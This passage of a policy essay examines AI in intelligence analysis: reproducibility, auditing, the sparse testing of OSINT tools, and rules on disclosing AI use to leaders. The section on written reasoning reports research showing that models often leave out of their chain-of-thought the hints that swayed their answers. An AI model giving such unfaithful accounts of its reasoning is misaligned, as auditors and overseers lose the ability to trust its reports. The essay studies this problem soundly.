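Language models usually choose each word partly at random, which is why the test asks the question twenty times. Engineers can turn the randomness off, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero, and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches whose size depended on how busy it was, and batch size changed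 the order of some additions, which changed the tiny rounding errors. The answers were identical until they reached his birthplace, which most gave as Queens and a few as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

An agency can therefore get exactly the same output each time if it accepts a loss of speed, but it usually won't need to. If nineteen of twenty runs give estimates between 77 and 83 per cent, differences in wording matter little. If the estimates range from 40 to 90 per cent, that range is worth reporting to the leader, who would otherwise have received only the first estimate.

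Losing the model would be harder to repair. Companies retire old models within a few years, sometimes sooner, while an inquiry into an intelligence failure may begin long after the failure. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes a later rerun possible in principle. Investigators would still need the company to run the model for them, probably on secret reports and inside a secure building. *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, proposes human-AI teams that learn continuously from new intelligence. Such a system could change within hours of issuing a warning, so auditors could examine the version that produced it only if someone had saved a copy at the time.

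A model that an agency keeps on its own computers avoids most of these problems, and it may not be much worse. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 survey of 74 studies, describes a test in which seven chatbots picked out Twitter posts relevant to cybersecurity. GPT-4 scored 0.94 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and an open-source model that could run locally scored 0.90. All seven did much worse at extracting the names and technical details in the posts, scoring about 25 per cent below specialised models. The models are old and the task was simple, so the gap between GPT-4 and the open-source model may not stay small for judgements about a missile force.

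### The reasons a model writes down

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but an auditor cannot assume that it shows how the model reached its conclusion. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor cannot take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

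*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) seems to give a much more encouraging result. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it was biased towards "yes" and produced the reasons afterwards. They found this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

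The same model looks very unreliable in one study and almost perfect in the other because the studies counted different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where something had swayed the model, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the influence. An auditor is mostly interested in the second kind of case. If the analyst's request mentioned that the minister expected an attack, and this nudged the model towards predicting one, the written reasoning might discuss fuel trucks and never refer to the minister. Both studies used models that are old by late 2026, and the newest ones may do better or worse.

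People behave in much the same way. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

So a model's written reasoning has no clear advantage over an analyst's own account. The standards require analysts to "show their work", and models can do so too, but in both cases the work shown may not be what led to the answer. With a model, however, an auditor who suspects that the minister's expectations influenced the answer can delete the line stating them from the logged request and run it again. If the answer falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the auditor has evidence that the line mattered, whatever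 reasons the model gave.

### How little anyone has tested

The case for auditable AI describes what agencies could build. The open-source intelligence survey suggests that researchers have checked very little of it, even in work that uses only public information. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination, the invention of false statements, as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system.

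That system, which retrieved passages from a purpose-built collection for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, and 96 per cent of its citations were accurate. But it failed to finish about one task in nine, and nobody else can repeat the test because the data were private. If the hallucination rate applied separately to each claim, about seven in ten papers with thirty claims would contain at least one hallucination.

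The survey found plenty of research on collecting and analysing information, but little on verification, reporting or support for decisions. It also found no shared benchmark for comparing systems. In a neighbouring field, *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) surveyed AI systems that answer questions from tables of data and similarly found that none had a systematic way to quantify the uncertainty of its results.

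No one had tested the agents, the systems that choose their own tools and searches, against deliberate deception either. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-2, a weak model even then, to write fake reports of computer attacks. Ten professional threat hunters accepted the fakes as genuine about as often as they accepted real reports. A perfect log would record such a fake with its correct date and address, and an auditor could follow every link back to it without learning that it was false. A source-removal test would be more useful, because it could at least show whether the whole judgement depended on that report.

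The survey recommends using models to help collect and sort material, and leaving verification, reporting and advice to analysts. This modest recommendation suits the state of the evidence. It also means an auditor would still have to interview analysts about the most important steps.

### Months for an inquiry, minutes for a briefing

Two articles in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, approach this problem from opposite directions. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, starts by defining intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers entrust an intelligence service to observe for them and interpret what it observes. A president can't attend a foreign cabinet meeting, so he relies on someone who recruits a person who can.

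A president who relies on an analyst to make sense of intelligence can hold that analyst to account. If the analyst entrusts part of this work to a model, she can answer for that part only if she has examined what the model did. This is a reason for her to run the source-removal test before she signs the paper.

Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried in *Software-Defined Intelligence* about agencies falling behind. He argues that generative AI has increased the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet their customers' demands. He sets out six forms of "software-defined intelligence", with investments and policy changes to support them, and warns that agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they notice. In *Agile Analysis*, Schlickenmaier (2023) had already proposed teams that combine analysts, collectors, data engineers and software developers, because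 commercial firms now sell satellite imagery and even signals intelligence to anyone.

Analysis that exists partly as software should be easier to rerun, so his programme could help auditors. But its purpose is to keep up with customers, and an agency in a hurry may not save the inputs or repeat the runs that an audit needs. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an earlier article in the same journal, puts more weight on examining how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate. Pfaff treats assessing confidence and bringing out dissent as part of analysts' sense-making, and both are easy to lose when a tool delivers a finished paragraph.

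An inquiry would gain most from good logs. Hanyok had to piece together the NSA's handling of the Gulf of Tonkin intercepts from the reports that survived. With saved inputs and a working copy of the model, investigators could remove the faulty translation and see within hours which later summaries changed. They would learn less about why officials believed the result, because logs don't record informal conversations. They might also have no human author to question. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to create its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

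In a briefing, AI helps with questions that someone has anticipated or that a search can answer. When Bundy asked in 1962 how the CIA knew what the Soviet missiles were, a good retrieval system might have found the reports on test firings and Penkovsky's documents almost immediately. But it couldn't have replaced Graybeal, who could explain the doubts about the missile's range because he had worked on the problem.

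Analysts who leave that work to a model may lose this ability. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had people write short essays, some with ChatGPT and some without. In the first session, 15 of the 18 who used ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of the 18 who wrote unaided. This study of essay writing is small and unreviewed. An analyst who has checked every paragraph should do better, but a president's second question is likely to be harder than quoting a sentence.

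The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are still trying out ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, and that validation can take hours or days. Training would help too. The open-source survey mentions experienced cyber analysts who rated their familiarity with language models at a median of 2 out of 5. The essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) recommends basic AI literacy for analysts, without the specialised statistics needed to build the tools.

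For now, AI helps the inquiry more than the briefing. An agency could make it more useful in the briefing by having the analyst who will brief the president run the source-removal test herself. She would then know beforehand that the 80 per cent figure falls to 35 without the supply officer's account, and she would have reread it that morning to find out why.

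## Must agencies disclose that AI shaped an assessment?

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an audience in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) and the other published accounts of his speech don't give the report's subject. It isn't public whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out, who received it, or whether its readers knew that AI had generated it.

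Even the machine's role in the report is unclear. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story, calls the report "fully autonomous", and Semafor says it involved no humans. Ellis may have meant that a system chose the topic, searched the files, wrote the text and sent it out, or that an officer typed a question and nobody edited the answer. "Intelligence report" could also mean either a raw report, such as a summary of what one agent said, or a finished assessment.

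AI can also shape an assessment that people sign. According to Defense One, Ellis promised that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do their thinking for them. Many leaders read only the key judgements. Those in the 2002 Iraq estimate left out the source of the claim about mobile laboratories. A model that deleted "probably" from a key judgement could do more harm than one that wrote a little-read report on foreign shipping on its own.

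Until June 2026, a narrow published American rule required agencies to tell leaders about AI use. Since then, no published American rule has clearly required them to disclose either kind of use, except in some open-source work.

### The 2024 rule on warning readers

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. It led to the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which set detailed rules for AI in the computer systems agencies use for intelligence and military work.

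The framework barred agencies from producing and disseminating reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless they included sufficient warnings for readers to recognise this. The rule was in a list of prohibited uses that also included removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "solely" left a large gap. Suppose a fusion model's line "launchers preparing to move, garrison three, 0.87" was the main reason for a warning about Country A, and an analyst added a paragraph on the yearly exercise. The warning would no longer be based solely on AI, so the analyst would not have to mention the model. The rule also may not have covered a machine-written summary of ten agents' reports, because the facts in it came from people. And the framework prohibited using AI "with the intent or purpose" of sending out unmarked analysis,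 so it might have excused an agency that forgot the label.

Where the rule did apply, readers would have learned only that the analysis was based solely on AI. That is still useful, because a leader who knows that no analyst has vouched for a judgement can ask for an analyst to review it.

The framework required more of the agencies themselves. It presumed that using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis was "high impact". Before using AI this way, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators in how it might fail. It also needed a process to reduce over-reliance on the system. As far as practicable, it had to document the general provenance and quality of the data behind a commercial model, and have someone outside the development team evaluate the system. A leader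 who saw the warning could therefore have asked for the risk assessment and test results, which should already have existed.

These rules were still in force when Ellis spoke. If the CIA's report was based solely on AI outputs and went to readers, it should have carried a warning, but the accounts of his speech don't mention one.

### Memorandum 11 and the missing policy

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework fulfilled a requirement of NSM-25, so the rescission almost certainly covers the framework and its duty to warn readers.

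The public text of Trump's national security memorandum on AI does not require agencies to tell readers when they have used AI. His main aim was to speed up AI adoption and give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for its lawful use. The memorandum defines those four qualities, but none of the definitions covers whether an analyst can explain an output or trace it to its sources. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

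Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 90 days, until 3 September, to replace the framework with a policy for governing AI in national security systems. No such policy seems to be public as of early October. Officials may have missed the deadline, or issued the policy without publishing it. A classified annex was due by the same date and could contain a disclosure rule that outsiders can't see.

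The policy may not do much for readers. The Committee usually handles the security of secret computer systems, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* describes the Committee's role in terms of cybersecurity. The heads of the intelligence agencies, whose staff know the tradecraft standards, have only a consulting role. Trump also wanted the policy to match the civilian rules on AI as far as appropriate, and named OMB's memorandum M-25-21 as an example.

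The Department of Homeland Security already refers to M-25-21 in its own AI directive, which covers the department's intelligence offices. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the directive defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on areas such as health and safety or strategic assets. A missile warning might qualify, but an agency could reply that the president acted on the analysts' judgement and that the model was only one of the things they had considered. That reply becomes easier to make as more people handle the model's output before it reaches a leader.

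In September 2026, the department revised the directive to let its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including prohibitions. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and can't waive laws or government-wide policy. The department could therefore waive a duty to warn readers if that duty existed only in its own directive, but not if it came from the new national policy.

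### The duties that remain

ODNI issued ICD 203 and ICD 206, its directives on tradecraft and sourcing, in 2015, so they are not guidance associated with a 2024 memorandum. Analysts should still describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. A fusion model that supports a main judgement is surely one of those methods, and a careful analyst would conclude that she has to mention it. If she cites its output directly, she also has to add an endnote.

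A less careful analyst could read the same directives differently. Nobody discloses that they used a search engine or a spelling checker, and she might treat a language model that found the reports and drafted the summary the same way. ODNI's 2020 principles of AI ethics came closer to a rule. The agencies promised customers "appropriate transparency" about their AI methods and uses, within the limits of security, but each agency could decide what was appropriate.

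Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 is more specific but covers less. It governs how analysts cite open-source intelligence and publicly or commercially available information, and it extends to the AI tools they use in that work. It applies to an analyst who has a model summarise Country A's newspapers, but not to one who has the same model summarise secret agents' reports. Leaders need disclosure more for the agents' reports, because perhaps twelve people are allowed to read them, while almost anyone on a minister's staff could check a summary against the newspapers.

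Part of the duty to describe sources is in the 2004 reform law, which no president can rescind by memorandum. It requires an official to check whether intelligence products properly describe the quality and reliability of their sources and distinguish the underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions and judgements. A fusion model's output doesn't fit easily into either category, because it is neither an agent's report nor an analyst's judgement. Congress could settle the matter with a sentence in one of its annual intelligence authorisation acts, and that rule would outlast a change of president.

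Breaches of the tradecraft standards can have consequences, though sometimes very late. The CIA (2026) reported that in February 2026 its director ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products from the past decade. He said that they fell short of the standards and were not independent of political considerations, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The announcement was about political bias, so it doesn't show that the agency would retract a paper for concealing its use of AI. Even if it did, a retraction several years later would not help a leader who had already acted on the paper.

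### Britain and other allies

Hughes and other British researchers recommended in 2024 that PHIA set a threshold above which decision-makers should be told that an assessment uses AI-enriched intelligence. They also recommended standard terms for describing AI's limitations. A threshold makes more sense than labelling every AI-enriched assessment, because even one based on a machine translation counts as AI-enriched.

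In 2025 PHIA issued guidance on explaining uncertainty, but Britain does not seem to have published a threshold for when agencies must disclose the use of AI, though one may exist in internal guidance. The published standards help indirectly. Analysts keep a fully referenced copy, which should lead a later inquiry to the model's output, and any weakness in the model would belong in the statement that accompanies their confidence rating.

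Under the statement, however, a minister would hear about a model the analysts doubted but might hear nothing about one they trusted. If a trusted model then failed for the first time, in conditions nobody had tested, the minister would have had no reason to ask about it.

Other published allied rules are either very general or don't apply to intelligence. NATO members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but didn't specify what a reader of an assessment should be told. Australia's policy on AI in government requires departments to publish statements about how they use AI, but exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments wrote the Australian and European rules mainly to protect the public and had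 good reasons to exempt secret work, but as a result presidents and ministers, who are allowed to see that work, don't benefit from the rules either.

The gaps matter more when agencies share intelligence. An American analyst who receives a judgement from London may not know that a model contributed to it, in which case she can't disclose it. The same problem will grow within the United States. In Memorandum 11, Trump told agencies to start exchanging AI models and data across their separate networks by early October. One agency's model output can then appear in another's assessment, so any duty to disclose would have to start with whoever ran the model, and the label would have to stay with the output when it is shared.

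### Do labels help the reader?

The best argument for disclosure is that leaders won't ask about a model if they don't know it was used. The senior British officials who demanded corroboration for AI-derived claims in the 2024 exercise could do so only because someone had told them AI was involved. A label on an autonomous report also warns the leader that there may be no author to question.

A bare "AI-derived" label may still mislead readers, because it doesn't show how likely a detection is to be right. One of the launcher detector's detections might have a 15 per cent chance of being right and another an 89 per cent chance, yet both would carry the same label. A president might ignore the stronger detection out of dislike for AI, or act on the weaker one out of admiration for it.

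A more reassuring label could be worse. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more often when researchers called it extensively tested, though the label meant nothing. A minister might likewise be more inclined to follow an assessment labelled "produced by an approved system", even though she wouldn't know whether the approval covered the situation she faced.

New American terminology could make disclosures of AI use misleading. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in reports, policy documents and other official material. According to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, the order for now uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition is broad enough to include the launcher detector, so if the order applies to classified assessments, a detection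 with a 15 per cent chance of being right would be labelled "derived from super intelligence". The abbreviation could also mislead, because "SI" already stands for "special intelligence" on American classified documents and marks material from intercepted communications. A hurried reader could easily take an AI label to mean that the information came from an intercept.

A disclosure rule also has to specify when a label should appear. If Ellis's plans succeed, AI will contribute to nearly every CIA assessment within a couple of years, so a rule that covered any use would label almost all of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agency issues 100 assessments in a month. AI helps somehow with 95, a main judgement depends on AI in ten, and AI alone produces two of those ten.

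| When the agency adds a label | Assessments labelled | AI-dependent ones labelled | Chance that a labelled one is AI-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped in any way | 95 | 10 of 10 | 11% |
| AI alone produced it | 2 | 2 of 10 | 100% |
| A main judgement depends on AI | 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| The same, with some analysts' mistakes | 13 | 8 of 10 | 62% |

Without any label, a reader would know only that one assessment in ten depended on AI. Among assessments labelled for any AI use, the share would be only 11 per cent, and readers would soon stop noticing the label. The label for AI alone, roughly the 2024 rule, is accurate but misses eight of the ten assessments that depended on AI. Labelling by dependence works much better, even if analysts miss two of the ten and wrongly mark five others.

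It is also harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether the judgement depends on the model. Analysts can treat the model's output like any other source and ask whether the judgement would hold without it. They shouldn't exempt tasks that sound routine, such as translation. When the Department of Homeland Security makes an arrest or denies a benefit, it doesn't count using AI for translation as relying solely on AI, and for most paperwork that seems reasonable. But the Marines' mistaken warning in August 1964 rested partly on their translation of one phrase, and if a model had chosen that translation, the president would have needed to know.

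If leaders discount assessments labeled as AI-assisted, an analyst who believes her warning is right will be tempted to hide the model's role by rewriting its paragraph in her own words. An agency that wants to look modern may be tempted to credit AI with work that people mostly did. Logs of what the model received and produced would let a reviewer catch both, but only after the assessment had gone out.

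Some leaders will use an AI label in bad faith. An official who wants a war can dismiss a reassuring assessment as the work of a chatbot, much as policymakers tried to discredit unwelcome intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. But leaders can misuse a source descriptor or a dissent in the same way, and few people would withhold those for that reason. Secrecy is a better reason to leave some details out, since an enemy who learned exactly what a detector could recognise might learn how to fool it. Disclosing that a model identified the object, and that nobody has yet checked the image, reveals very little.

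Most of the trouble with AI labels comes from applying one word to a whole document. An analyst could instead put the disclosure next to the claim that depends on the model, as she would with any other source: "An image model identified the launchers. One of our imagery analysts has checked two of the three photographs and agrees. The third is too cloudy to judge." Readers then have little reason to over-trust or dismiss the claim, because they have the facts a suspicious reader would ask for. The leader also learns that there is an analyst to call.

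The disclosure would be most at risk in a crisis. ICD 206 allows a 30-day delay for the sourcing of urgent papers, and an agency might reasonably assume that the delay also covers disclosure of its AI tools. A future rule should not allow that delay, at least for judgements that depend on a model. An analyst could write the three sentences above in a minute, and after a month it will already be clear whether the launchers moved.
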